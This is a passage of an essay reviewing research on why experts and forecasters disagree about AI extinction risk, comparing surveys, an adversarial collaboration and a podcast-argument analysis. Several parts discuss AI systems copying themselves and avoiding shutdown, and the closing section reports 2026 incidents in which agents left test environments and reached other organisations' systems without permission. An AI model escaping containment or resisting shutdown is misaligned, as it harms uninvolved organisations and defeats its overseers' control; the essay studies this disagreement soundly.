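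Researchers can still study how people revise their credences. Members of a standing panel could report their credences shortly before and after a scheduled event, such as the publication of a safety test, and say whether they had read the results. They could also record in advance how far each possible result would move them. McCaslin and colleagues propose a check of this kind for when their questions start to resolve in 2030. If Ben has said that a certain failure would raise his credence from 1% to 10%, but he stays at 1% after it happens, Ana will have learned that it was never his crux.

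## What studies of AI risk disputes have found

Researchers have looked for the source of disagreement about AI risk without relying on known outcomes. One team had opponents argue for two months, another compared arguments people had made in public, and a single researcher asked AI experts which claims they accept and which ideas they know.

### Two months of argument

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament in which the median AI expert put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. Participants had an incentive to persuade each other, but neither group changed the other's forecasts much. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues tried to find out why in a follow-up study, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024). The journal *Risk Analysis* published a version of the study in December 2025.

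The follow-up was an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out what would change their minds. It ran for eight weeks in April and May 2023. Eleven participants, nine superforecasters and two experts, were sceptics who had put the risk of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament and explained their forecasts well. The other eleven were AI safety researchers and well-informed generalists whom the organisers expected to put the risk above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, recommended some of this second group.

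The question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant human extinction, or a collapse that kept the world economy below $1 trillion a year or the population below one million for at least a million years.

The sceptics read a series of essays on AI risk, and most of them attended question sessions with specialists from organisations such as DeepMind. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group, where they had to summarise each other's views. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

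| | Median before | Median after | Mean before | Mean after | Range after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% | 2.4% to 55% |
| Sceptical | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% | 0.0001% to 2% |

Ana's 20% is the same as the concerned group's final median. Ben's 1% would have made him more worried than most of the sceptics.

At the start, the median odds were 1:3 in the concerned group and 1:999 among the sceptics, which differ by a factor of 333. At the end, they were 1:4 and about 1:832, which differ by a factor of about 208. The gap therefore shrank by a fifth in percentage points, but by only about 8% in log-odds.

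Even this small change had little to do with the debate. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them. Three of the six said they did so because policymakers and the public were taking AI more seriously after the release of GPT-4. Another had learned more about how often other species died out after humans arrived. One moved some probability from an existential catastrophe to a takeover by AI, and one gave no reason. Five sceptics raised their estimates and four lowered them, while another only corrected a typing error.

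Before the eight weeks began, the sceptics had already spent months in a tournament about AI risk, so their 0.10% included whatever weight they gave the case for it. News about AI also reached everyone while the project was running. For both reasons, the eight weeks were not a before-and-after test of that case.

Other adversarial collaborations have had mixed effects on people's beliefs too. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of scholars who had taken part in one reported that beliefs had changed, 24% reported no change, and about 41% gave a more complicated answer.

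### Four possible explanations

Rosenberg and colleagues considered four reasons why the groups might disagree:

1. They had not engaged enough with each other's arguments, or had not understood them.
2. They expected different things to happen by 2030.
3. They expected different things to happen in the longer run.
4. They had different views of the world in general, not just of AI.

The researchers found moderate evidence against misunderstanding as the source of the disagreement. At the end of the project, participants listed the three best arguments on each side. The concerned group's list of sceptical arguments closely resembled the sceptics' own. Both included the points that many things would have to go wrong, that killing everyone is hard, and that the case for concern is mostly theoretical. The sceptics listed the concerned group's arguments about as accurately. However, the researchers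 judged the resemblance themselves, and some participants still complained that the other group misunderstood them.

The lists also contain a disagreement about how to structure the argument. Several sceptics wrote that extinction would require a long series of events, some of them very unlikely. One concerned participant replied that survival also requires many things to go right. Soares and Carlsmith had the same dispute over whether to list the steps needed for catastrophe or for survival. Two people who agree about how AI works could reach different overall probabilities because they structure the argument differently, but Rosenberg and colleagues didn't measure how much of the gap this explained.

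### Why events before 2030 explain so little

The researchers and participants collected about 250 ideas for cruxes to test whether near-term expectations divided the groups. The researchers turned the best ideas into 33 questions, and people spent about ten minutes on each. The researchers also developed four of the questions for longer study.

One of the strongest cruxes was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, or a similar body would find by 2030 that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Using the crux scores described earlier, Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents by about 5% on average, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

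The sceptics would become more worried if testers found such abilities, because a demonstration would confirm what had been only theory. The concerned group would become less worried if years of progress passed without such a finding. The groups' other cruxes had little in common. The concerned group's best questions were mostly about whether researchers could make AI systems pursue the right goals, while the sceptics' were mostly about lethal technologies and AI systems that seek power harmfully. Near-term economic effects, a common topic in public debate, were a weak crux for both groups.

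For at least half the people in each group, the answer to some question would tell them 5% to 10% as much as learning whether the catastrophe would happen. For example, suppose a concerned participant puts the risk at 25%, and would lower it to 6.2% if a certain event happened and raise it to 29.7% if it didn't. If the event has a 20% chance of happening, finding out whether it happens would tell the participant about that much. The drop to 6.2% is a large change for one person, but the same event might not change a sceptic's view at all.

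In its summary of the project, the Forecasting Research Institute suggests that when people disagree a lot, probably no single question would greatly reduce their disagreement, since otherwise they would already disagree less. This doesn't hold for a perfect double crux, where two people disagree only about whether an event will happen. But the experts and superforecasters in the 2022 tournament often gave similar answers about near-term developments, and if people agree on what will happen by 2030, no event before then can be a perfect double crux for them.

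The 5% figure probably understates how much participants could learn by 2030. It applies to one question at a time, and the researchers didn't ask how participants would react if several surprising things happened together. They also asked participants only what they would think if an event happened, and calculated from that what they would think if it didn't.

Rosenberg and colleagues also suggest that their participants may have pictured different events when they answered the same question. Asked whether an AI will resist being shut down, a worried person may imagine a system defying a powerful government, while a sceptic imagines a minor case that barely meets the definition. Where this happened, the two sides would have seemed to disagree about what an event implied, when they actually disagreed about which version of it was likely.

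### Longer periods and wider harms

The two groups were much closer when they considered the next thousand years and a wider range of harms, which included extinction, the human population falling by half, and average well-being below 4 out of 10. The concerned group's median estimate was 40% and the sceptics' was 30%, so their odds differed by a factor of only 1.6. The concerned group expected most of this risk to come before 2100, while the sceptics spread it more evenly over the whole period.

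The groups' dates for when AI would displace humans are about 400 years apart, which suggests that they disagree about timing. But their answers to the thousand-year question don't show that timing is their only disagreement, because that question changed the list of harms as well as the period. A sceptic might have given a high answer because he thinks AI could make people miserable, rather than because he expects extinction after 2100.

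Participants also estimated the chance of a less extreme harm over the same period, namely that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year span before 2100. The median estimate was 32% in the concerned group and 1% among the sceptics.

Dividing each group's estimate for an existential catastrophe by its estimate for mass death shows roughly how likely the group thought mass death was to lead to an existential catastrophe. The result is about 63% for the concerned group (20% divided by 32%) and 12% for the sceptics (0.12% divided by 1%). These results differ by a factor of about 5, and the groups' estimates for mass death differ by a factor of 32. Multiplied together, these give the full factor of 167 between 20% and 0.12%. On a logarithmic scale, about a third of the groups' disagreement comes from whether mass death would lead to an existential catastrophe.

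This calculation is crude, because the medians may belong to different people and an existential catastrophe could happen more slowly. But it fits the sceptics' claim that killing everyone is hard. It also fits a reader's comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary. He said he largely agreed with the concerned group but thought extinction was perhaps five times less likely than an extremely bad outcome.

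Rosenberg and colleagues identify four long-term questions that drive the disagreement. The questions are how long it will take for AI to far surpass humans in everything relevant, how often AI systems will develop goals that could lead to extinction, whether killing everyone will remain difficult for an advanced AI, and how well society will respond. These closely match steps in the standard argument for AI risk, so an opponent could describe disagreement on any of them as rejecting a step. But people could also have held beliefs about these questions before they read any such argument.

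### Different views of the world

The evidence for general differences in worldview comes mainly from the reasons participants gave. These include the starting assumptions described earlier and the sceptics' reluctance to rely on multi-step theoretical arguments.

The sceptics seem to distrust such arguments as a belief that evidence could change rather than as a fixed rule, because they named findings that would change their minds. If testers showed that an AI system could copy itself and avoid shutdown, the sceptics would no longer need an argument for those parts of the case. The Forecasting Research Institute would like to know whether the same people distrust long arguments about other subjects or only about AI, and whether trusting such arguments makes forecasts more or less accurate.

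For both groups, one of the most informative questions was whether their own peers would change their minds about AI risk. Rosenberg and colleagues think the more likely explanation is that people would take a change of mind among those they trust as a sign of surprising new evidence, though it may also be conformity. If they are right, the views within each group are not fully independent, so the eleven people on each side provide less evidence than eleven strangers would.

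### Taking apart arguments from a podcast

An interview can show which premises people rely on, even if they never give a probability. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to compare arguments about AI from the Lex Fridman podcast, a series of long interviews with scientists, entrepreneurs and others. They covered nearly all of the first 493 episodes, from April 2018 to March 2026. Two language models did each task separately, and a third compared their answers and made the final decision. The process had five main stages:

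1. Summarise what each guest said about the effects of AI, and pick out the conclusions.
2. List the premises that support each conclusion, including any that the guest left unstated.
3. Pair every optimistic conclusion on a topic with every pessimistic one, and keep the pairs that no single person could consistently believe.
4. Find the claims in the two arguments that contradict each other.
5. Ask whether each contradiction would disappear if another one were resolved. If it wouldn't, it is a *root* difference.

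According to *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, the AI researcher Yann LeCun puts the risk of an AI catastrophe below 1%, while the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts it at 99%. Yampolskiy's odds are therefore more than 9,800 times LeCun's.

LeCun concluded that people overstate the catastrophic risks of AI and that developing AI gradually can make those risks manageable. He expects systems as smart as a cat to come first, with engineers adding safeguards at each stage, much as they made turbojets safe over decades. He also thinks people can use good AI systems against any that go rogue. Yampolskiy concluded that controlling superintelligence is effectively impossible in the long run. He compared controlling it to building a perpetual motion machine, because permanent safety would require the most complex software ever written to stay free of errors for a century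 or more, even while modifying itself.

Koçak and colleagues report seven contradictions between these arguments, three of which are root contradictions. The first is about a forecast of whether AI will advance gradually enough for safety measures to keep up. The second is about a causal claim that good AI systems could stop rogue ones and make failures recoverable. The third is about the factual question of whether the history of people inventing countermeasures to new technologies applies to a risk that allows no second chance. In their analysis, the other four, including whether better AI is also safer AI, depend on the forecast.

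The podcast contained 87 optimistic and 106 pessimistic conclusions about existential risk. After excluding pairs from the same speaker, the researchers compared 9,182 pairs and judged 7,526 of them incompatible. They located a contradiction in 7,477 of these. The table gives the average make-up of a pair. Its last two columns show how common each type of premise was in the arguments and how often the root differences were of that type.

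| Type of premise | Example | Share of premises | Share of root differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | Good AI systems can be used to stop rogue ones. | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecast | Superintelligence will emerge gradually. | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Factual | Nobody has kept complex software free of errors indefinitely. | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Evaluative | Extraordinary claims require extraordinary proof. | 16.6% | 11.1% |
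| Definitional | Permanent control of AI amounts to a perpetual safety machine. | about 5.5% | about 4% |

The definitional figures are the remainder after the other four types are counted. Causal claims and forecasts account for two thirds of the root differences but only about two fifths of the premises. Factual claims are common, but they account for a much smaller share of the root differences than of the premises. This may be partly because speakers choose facts that nobody will dispute, such as Yampolskiy's premise that perpetual motion is impossible.

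The thousands of pairs provide less evidence than their number suggests, because they all come from the same 193 conclusions and one conclusion can appear in about a hundred pairs. To account for this, Koçak and colleagues repeatedly resampled the conclusions instead of the pairs. Causal differences still exceeded the share of causal premises by 6.4 to 16.9 percentage points, and forecasts by 11.1 to 19.0.

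Two doctoral students checked 200 of the extracted arguments, accepted 196 without reservation, and found nothing invented. They checked only how well the models had extracted the arguments from summaries, not whether the models had compared opposing arguments correctly.

### Why a faulty step is hard to find this way

The comparison of LeCun and Yampolskiy gives some reason to doubt the labels. LeCun forecasts that superintelligence will emerge gradually. The claim set against his is that AI systems will keep improving, modify themselves and come into contact with malicious people, and both could easily be true. Even if Yampolskiy accepted that progress would be gradual, he could still argue that nobody can keep software free of errors forever. He and LeCun seem to disagree about what follows from the forecast, specifically whether gradual progress makes AI controllable.

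LeCun could also accept part of Yampolskiy's conclusion, that nobody can guarantee AI will be safe. Nobody can guarantee that aircraft will never crash either, yet people manage the risk of flying. Going from the lack of a guarantee to the claim that catastrophe is likely takes a further inference, which a critic of Yampolskiy might want to dispute.

The method can hardly detect such objections, because Koçak and colleagues assume that speakers intend their arguments to be coherent. When a conclusion doesn't follow from what someone said, the models add an implicit premise. They did this for 76% of the conclusions about AI in the podcast. Suppose Ana argued that AI systems will seek power because it is useful to them. The models would probably add the premise that AI systems seek whatever is useful to them. If Ben thought her conclusion didn't follow, the difference would appear in the results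 as a disagreement about a causal premise.

Adding unstated premises to an argument is a fair way to report what someone probably meant, but it repairs faulty arguments before anyone can count them. Many causal premises are also reasoning steps. For example, "Better AI is safer AI" is a belief about the world, but it is also the step from "AI will get better" to "AI will get safer". So the 40% could include disagreements about both background beliefs and reasoning steps.

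The models found no contradiction between the premises in 49 of the incompatible pairs. These are the pairs where a faulty step might be visible, since two valid arguments can't reach incompatible conclusions unless their premises conflict somewhere. But in the examples that Koçak and colleagues give from their other debates, the speakers were discussing different questions. For instance, the economist Paul Krugman was talking about whether automation is unusually fast, while the AI researcher Andrew Ng was talking about which problems deserve attention.

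In a dispute with Eliezer Yudkowsky, the investor Marc Andreessen did attack the argument's logic. He said that the case for existential risk contradicts itself, because it involves AI systems clever enough to destroy the world but so limited that a bug or blind obedience to a rule could derail them. He also said that nobody can test it. The models classified the charge of self-contradiction as a causal difference and that of untestability as a factual one. Koçak and colleagues say that this dispute is partly about what counts as evidence, and they acknowledge that their categories don't separate such disputes from disagreements about the world.

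Some rules of reasoning are classified as values. The table's evaluative example is Andreessen's principle that extraordinary claims require extraordinary proof. This is a rule about how much evidence to demand, much like Ben's distrust of long arguments, and not a judgment about what would be good or bad for humanity.

The podcast provides little evidence that worried people rely on much longer arguments. Across all AI topics, pessimistic conclusions had an average of 5.85 premises and optimistic ones 5.47. This fits Soares's point that the case for optimism also has several steps.

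### Experts who have not met the argument

Some people may disagree with the case for AI risk because they have never studied it, so they haven't rejected a particular step and may not have a settled background belief that rules it out. Severin Field tested this explanation in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025). He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and 111 answered.

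Field asked how well they knew four ideas from research on AI safety:

| Idea | Never heard of it, or only heard of it | Know a little | Know a fair amount, or know it well |
|---|---|---|---|
| The alignment problem: making AI systems reliably pursue human values and interests | 33% | 20% | 47% |
| Scalable oversight: supervising AI systems that are more capable than people | 58% | 19% | 23% |
| Instrumental convergence | 63% | 16% | 21% |
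| Coherent extrapolated volition: having AI pursue what people would want if they were wiser and better informed | 77% | 15% | 8% |

The middle column is the percentage left after subtracting the other two from 100%. It explains an apparent conflict in the paper, whose abstract states that only 21% of the experts had heard of instrumental convergence. That 21% is the share who knew the idea well or fairly well. More than 37% had heard of it, since 37% knew at least a little about it and some of the other 63% had heard the name.

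Just over half of the experts (51%) agreed that sufficiently advanced AI systems will spontaneously develop drives towards self-preservation and control, which is close to what instrumental convergence predicts. Only 37% knew even a little about the term, so at least 14% of the experts must have accepted something like the idea without knowing more than its name.

The link between familiarity and concern is also weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and agreeing that people overstate catastrophic risks was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for only about 5% of the variation in the answers. About ten safety researchers, most of them from the fellowship that funded the survey, may have contributed much of the correlation. They know the terms because of their work and probably chose that work because they were worried. Among people who knew scalable oversight at least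 fairly well, 15% agreed that we can always turn off AI systems that behave badly, compared with 41% of the others. This difference is larger, but the same researchers may have contributed much of it too.

### Two clusters of belief

Field also asked people how far they agreed with nine statements, and found that some answers were correlated. People who thought future AI systems would be tools without goals of their own were also likely to think we could always turn them off and that the catastrophic risks are overstated. Others thought AI systems would develop drives of their own and that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe. Field calls these views "AI as controllable tool" and "AI as uncontrollable agent".

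Several of these statements concern separate steps in the standard argument. Whether AI systems have goals belongs to step 2, whether they seek power belongs to step 4, and whether people can switch them off belongs to step 5. If experts assessed each step separately, their doubts about one step would often be a poor guide to their doubts about another. The clusters suggest that the answers have a general common source, perhaps a view of what kind of thing AI is. Or people may first decide whether they are worried and then answer the other questions to match. Field connected answers with correlations as low as 0.25, so many experts don't fit neatly into either cluster.

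After rating the nine statements, each expert read one of four randomly assigned texts and then rated the statements again. The texts were an account of the danger by Stuart Russell, co-author of a leading AI textbook; an older warning about technology by the computer scientist Bill Joy; a dramatic near-future scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner; and, as a comparison, a *WIRED* article about AI that did not discuss existential risk. Concern rose slightly, but Field found no statistically significant effect. The experts found Russell's text the most convincing.

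We can't conclude much from this result. Only 87 people continued past the reading, about 22 for each text, so the study could easily have missed a modest effect. The texts also took less than five minutes to read, which is hardly enough to make up for never having studied a subject.

The Forecasting Research Institute's project is a better test of whether learning more changes minds, because its sceptics spent a median of 80 hours on the question. They barely changed their views, but the researchers had chosen people who still put the risk below 1% after a long tournament, which excluded anyone the arguments had already convinced. Unfamiliarity can't explain why those eleven sceptics disagreed with the concerned group, but it could still explain the views of many AI researchers who have never looked into the matter. The newcomers in Kestin and Soares's Harvard audience did become more worried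 after one evening.

### Do people disagree about values?

None of the three studies suggests that differing values are the main source of disagreement about existential risk. The sceptics in the adversarial collaboration still cared about catastrophic risk. One wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk", and another thought that a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity called for the same policies as a 25% chance. Similarly, in Field's survey, 43% of experts agreed that catastrophic risks are overstated, but 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about them, so at least 20% agreed with both.

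The podcast study gives the most direct evidence, since only 11% of root differences on existential risk were evaluative. The method can find disagreements about values where they are common, as in a debate about AI companions, where evaluative differences made up 33% of the total. Eugenia Kuyda, who makes a companion app, cited data showing that 80% of conversations made users feel better. The neuroscientist Andrew Huberman did not dispute such benefits but valued contact with real people more highly. In the debate about jobs, 48% of the root differences were about forecasts.

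Koçak and colleagues treat the adversarial collaboration as independent confirmation that causal beliefs and forecasts matter more than morals. It is weaker evidence than that, because the collaboration was about how likely a catastrophe is, and nobody in it counted disagreements about values. People can disagree about the likelihood of a catastrophe without disagreeing about what is good.

Values could still affect which claims people find believable. In Field's survey, people who never want anyone to build AI that surpasses the best human scientists mostly disagreed that we can always turn AI systems off, averaging 1.8 on a five-point scale. Those who want such AI soon averaged 3.4. They may want it soon because they think they could turn it off, or wanting it may lead them to think so. Rosenberg and colleagues also mention motivated reasoning as a possible reason so much discussion changed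 so few minds.

### What none of the studies isolates

The tests described earlier require the same people's credences before an argument, after it and at each of its steps. None of the studies recorded all three. The adversarial collaboration recorded credences at the start and end, but most participants already knew the arguments, and it didn't break down the main estimates by step. The podcast study broke arguments into premises but didn't record credences. Field measured opinions before and after people read a new text, but he recorded agreement with statements instead of probabilities.

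The same belief can therefore fall into a different category in each study. Suppose Ben expects AI systems to remain tools without goals of their own. Rosenberg and colleagues would treat this as a long-term expectation, Koçak and colleagues as a forecast, and Field as part of a general view of AI. But Ben also rejects step 2 of the standard argument.

The results weakly favour differences in belief over simple mistakes in logic. The podcast study reported few faulty steps, but this is hardly evidence either way, because it would have reported few even if the arguments were full of them. The adversarial collaboration is more informative. Its eleven sceptics spent a median of 80 hours each, so they had a good chance of finding any obvious logical error in the case for AI risk and showing it to the other side. None of the concerned participants who explained a lower estimate mentioned such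 an error. The sceptics could describe the case accurately but still gave it little weight, as we would expect if they doubted its premises or distrusted arguments of that kind.

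## What the difference means for persuasion

Explaining the case for AI risk again would probably not have persuaded those eleven sceptics, because they could already state it accurately. Ana should find out why Ben disagrees before she tries to persuade him, for example by asking how much the argument changed his credence when he first read it.

### Three conversations with Ben

Suppose Ben rejects a step in the argument. He thinks AI systems might well seize some power, but he doubts that people would be unable to take it back. Ana guesses that he has a low prior, so she spends half an hour telling him how quickly other technologies have changed the world. Ben already agrees that it could all happen by 2035, but he still doesn't see why people couldn't switch the systems off.

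Ana does better if she asks Ben which step he doubts. "The last one," he says. "You've told me how the AI gets into the computers, but not why we can't get it out." Ana answers that it would have copied itself somewhere else before anyone noticed. Ben replies that she is assuming nobody notices, and asks her to argue for that.

Ana had left out a premise, and now she can try to defend it. This may change her own estimate. If she had given the last step 90% without thinking about detection, and now considers 60% more reasonable, her overall estimate falls from 20% to about 13%. Explaining a step helps if Ben has missed something, but if Ana has, she needs to repair the step or give it up.

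Now suppose Ben finds no fault in the argument but has a low prior, because he expects large changes to take a long time. Ana repeats the five steps, and Ben says he already agreed with them on Tuesday. He is right to stay at 1%, because that estimate already takes the argument into account. But Ana has now heard him agree twice without changing his estimate, and she decides that he is being stubborn.

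If Ana instead asks Ben where his belief comes from, he will tell her about the firm that failed for twenty years to replace its accounting software. She asks whether the new software was bad or nobody could face moving the old records, and he says it was the records. When she asks what he would think if the software could have moved them itself, he says he would want to see a company where it had. Ana can look for such a company, and if she can't find one, she has a reason to expect slower change herself.

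Ana should also choose evidence by how strong Ben would find it. Suppose she assigns a likelihood ratio of 10 to a theoretical paper on the motives of AI systems, and Ben assigns it 1.2. She assigns a ratio of 2 to figures on how fast firms adopt AI, and Ben assigns them 4. The paper would raise his probability from 1% to 1.2%, while the figures would raise it to 3.9%. She should therefore send the figures, though she will be tempted to send the paper because it convinced her. But she shouldn't pass on only the alarming figures, because Ben would have good reason to discount them once he found out.

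Finally, suppose Ben has never read the case for AI risk, and his 1% comes from films and headlines. When Ana asks which step he rejects, he doesn't know what the steps are, so he says he supposes a computer can't hate us. Nobody had claimed that it could, but now that he has raised the objection, he spends the evening defending it. Asking where his optimism comes from wouldn't work much better, because he has hardly thought about the subject.

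Ana should tell Ben the argument. "An AI would be dangerous if it were very good at getting something we don't want," she says, "even if it didn't hate us." Ben says he thought she meant it would turn evil. His estimate of the risk might rise to 5% or stay at 1%, but either way they can start to find out whether they disagree about a step in the argument or about a background belief. Ana also shouldn't assume that an expert already knows the argument, since many experts in Field's survey barely knew its main ideas.

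### How far one argument moves people

AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* reports the effect of giving everyone the same kind of remedy, a short argument. In 2024 AI Impacts polled about 570 Americans in four rounds, 500 of them in the main round. People estimated how likely very advanced AI was to cause human extinction or substantially disempower humanity, read one of eleven arguments, rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5, and then gave their estimate again.

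In the main round, 20% of people raised their estimates, 15% lowered them and 65% left them unchanged. The real arguments raised estimates by about 1.3 percentage points on average. If the people who changed their estimates had picked a direction by tossing a coin, they would have split at least this unevenly about 7% of the time, so even the direction of the effect is a little uncertain. For someone starting at 24%, the average estimate before reading, a rise of 1.3 points means a likelihood ratio of about 1.07, which would take Ben from 1% to 1.07%.

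An average like this mixes people who needed the argument with people who had already heard it or who doubted one of its steps. It could hide a few large, sensible changes of mind, or it could be mostly noise. For example, one participant rated an argument 4 out of 5 for how compelling it was, then lowered their estimate from 26% to 0%.

In the first round, AI Impacts printed counterarguments under each argument. Of 40 people, 21 lowered their estimates and 7 raised them, a split that chance alone would rarely produce. When AI Impacts removed the counterarguments in later rounds, estimates rose overall, although the rounds also differed in who took part.

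People may have responded reasonably to counterarguments that pointed out weak steps, or they may lean towards whatever they read last. One commenter suggested printing a reply under each counterargument to try to cancel the effect of merely seeing that a counterargument exists. Under either explanation, Ana gains little by persuading Ben with a case that works only until he hears the other side, because he will hear it eventually.

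AI Impacts also included a control argument, which claimed only that AI might contribute substantially to making music. The poll introduced it, like the others, as an argument that advanced AI might threaten humanity. Respondents rated it the third most compelling of the eleven, but it was the third worst at raising their estimates. They may have been rating how well it supported its claim about music, which is easy to support. If so, we can't infer much from the ratings about whether the real arguments persuaded anyone of the danger. Ana should likewise ask Ben for his credence again rather than take "that's a good point" as a sign that he has changed his mind.

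The arguments that raised estimates most were about familiar human processes going wrong, such as AI giving people more dangerous tools. Arguments about powerful new agents, including the standard one, ranked lower, and an appeal to expert opinion ranked last. That appeal gave 5% as an example of the probability experts give to extinction, and a commenter suggested that people had moved towards that figure. The median estimate before reading was 11%, so for most participants that meant lowering their estimate. The same appeal might raise Ben's estimate, because he starts at 1%.

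AI Impacts calls the poll "small and scrappy" and did no careful error checking. The main round had only about 45 people per argument, so a repeat could easily produce a different ranking. People who answered with a slider changed their estimates more often than people who typed a number, probably because it is hard to set a slider to the same spot twice.

### An evening at Harvard

Kestin and Soares studied a longer attempt at persuasion, the event at Harvard in March 2026. Soares talked for about 13 minutes, discussed the case with Kestin for 35, and took questions for another 13. Kestin raised counterarguments he had collected beforehand. About 180 people attended, and 89 answered the survey both before and after.

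| Heard or read about the argument before | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

One more person had heard nothing. Everyone chose from seven ranges of probability, such as 40–60%, so these averages come from a few large changes. The nine newcomers who changed their answer each went up by about 20 points, or roughly one range. The experts' average change of −4 points comes from two people who each went down by about one range.

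None of the ten experts raised their estimates. Kestin and Soares call this result tentative, and it is weaker than it looks. Even if experts were just as likely to raise their estimates as the people who had heard a great deal, there would be about an 8% chance that none of the ten would.

The rise among newcomers would also look much smaller in someone like Ben. Their average estimate rose from about 50% before the event to 62%, which takes a likelihood ratio of about 1.6. The same ratio would move Ben only from 1% to 1.6%.

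People who already knew more moved less. Familiarity had no significant relationship with estimates before the event, but afterwards the people who knew less tended to give higher estimates than those who knew more. This doesn't fit the obvious explanation, which is that newcomers heard the argument for the first time while the others had already counted it, much like Ben when Ana repeats her five steps. If that were the reason, the people who knew the argument should have arrived with higher estimates.

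The effect of hearing the argument may wear off. Or the newcomers who came may have been unusual. Someone who knows the subject might attend whatever they think of it, but someone who has barely heard of it is more likely to attend a lecture on the end of humanity if the prospect already worries them.

Kestin and Soares suggest that experts could better understand the counterarguments, such as the idea that language models may be better placed to interpret human values because they learn from human data. A less flattering description for the speaker is that the experts could spot weak steps in his argument that newcomers missed. Social pressure may also have influenced the answers. The survey was anonymous, but people answered it straight after an hour in a room with a man who thinks AI could kill everyone, and those without a settled view may have been easiest to sway.

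Newcomers' confidence in their answers also rose the most, by 0.8 on a five-point scale. Kestin and Soares take the general rise in confidence, which tended to accompany a rise in estimates, as a sign that people really updated their beliefs. I don't think it is much evidence of that, because a persuasive speaker would make people more confident whether or not his argument was sound.

The study has limits besides its self-selected audience and Soares's double role as speaker and co-author. Only about half of the audience answered both surveys, and no control group heard a different talk. Kestin and Soares waited until after the event to ask people how familiar they had been with the subject, and people who had just learned a lot might underestimate what they knew before. They also didn't report a later survey to check whether the changes lasted. A better test would randomly assign newcomers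 to hear Soares, one of his critics or a talk on something else, and survey them all again a month later.

Neither the poll nor the Harvard event tailored its material to individuals. Some evidence from other subjects suggests that tailored replies work. *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies* (Dolan, 2025) describes an experiment by the psychologist Esther Boissin and colleagues, who asked 955 people to state a belief that most experts would reject and to say how confident they were in it. OpenAI's GPT-4o then argued against that belief in a short exchange. Confidence fell by about 12 points out of 100 for conspiracy theories and by about 6 for other beliefs, whether people thought they were talking to an AI or to an expert.

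Boissin thinks that many attempts at correction fail because they are incomplete or too generic. Her experiment doesn't quite show this, because nobody received a generic reply for comparison. GPT-4o probably also had an easier task than Ana, since it could cite facts against claims that most experts already reject. Still, if people will shift their views on a conspiracy theory after two rounds of conversation, Ana shouldn't be too quick to conclude that Ben can't be persuaded.

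### Arguments and demonstrations

Ben's reason for discounting arguments, that clever people can argue for almost anything, doesn't apply to events. The sceptics in the adversarial collaboration had said that demonstrations of dangerous abilities would shift their views. In the summer of 2026, several AI companies disclosed that their agents had left their testing environments and reached other organisations' systems without permission.

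However, a demonstration is evidence about only some of the steps, and it can raise the probability of one while lowering another's. In the earlier example, Ben reached 1% by multiplying 4% for catastrophic power-seeking by 25% for the rest of the argument. The incidents might lead him to raise the 4% to 12%. If he also takes the discovery of these agents as a sign that people usually catch such behaviour in time, he might lower the 25% to 8%. His overall estimate would still be about 1%, although he would have changed his mind considerably about how AI systems behave.

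Some writers who had doubts about the risk responded in roughly this way. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution column *Prepare ordinary workers for how AI will change their careers* (2026) is by a former software developer who had always assumed that a program under test stays where its developers put it. The incidents overturned that assumption, but he is "still not persuaded by many of the doom scenarios". Shin, in *AI doomsday fears are real, but panic isn’t the answer*, finds careful scepticism persuasive but was shocked by accounts of what the agents did. He favours continuing to develop AI with the strongest possible safeguards.

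The journalist who wrote DT Next's *Loss of control* met Soares in May and thought it would be premature at best to write about AI as an existential threat. After the incidents, the journalist thought more about Soares's argument and went back to interview him. The journalist's view of what was worth writing about had changed, but their estimate of how likely the threat was may not have changed much.

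Others looked at the same incidents and did not become much more worried. Hanania (2026), in *What if We're Already "Solving" Alignment?*, grants that there are reasons for concern but thinks people are underselling the case for optimism. He compares most of the worrying incidents to crash tests on cars without seatbelts, airbags or automatic braking. He also says new technologies nearly always bring risks, which usually appear quickly. In Bayesian terms, he would expect early accidents whether or not a catastrophe was coming, so for him their likelihood ratio is close to 1.

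The crash test comparison is useful because it identifies an auxiliary belief, that these tests reveal little about AI systems with their usual safeguards in place. Ana and Ben could look for evidence for or against this belief. But the comparison is incomplete, because a crash test dummy stays on the test track, while these agents reached organisations that had no part in the test. The barrier they got past was also itself a safeguard.

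Ajeya Cotra, one of the researchers who investigated the first incident, drew a far more alarming conclusion. She wrote that it felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover", according to The Nation's *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*. She and Hanania both looked into the incident in detail, so a lack of information probably doesn't explain most of their disagreement.

*Godfather of AI* (Egan, 2026) reports that at a conference in August, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton called the incidents "somewhat scary". But Hinton had already put the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 10% to 20%, so he wasn't a sceptic who changed his mind. Fei-Fei Li, another prominent computer scientist on the same panel, objected to "doomerism" but also found utopian talk unhelpful.

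These examples show that the incidents moved some doubters part of the way, but they don't show how common this was. People who changed their minds may be more likely to write articles about it than people who didn't. The examples are also people's own accounts of their reactions, not credences they recorded before and after the incidents.

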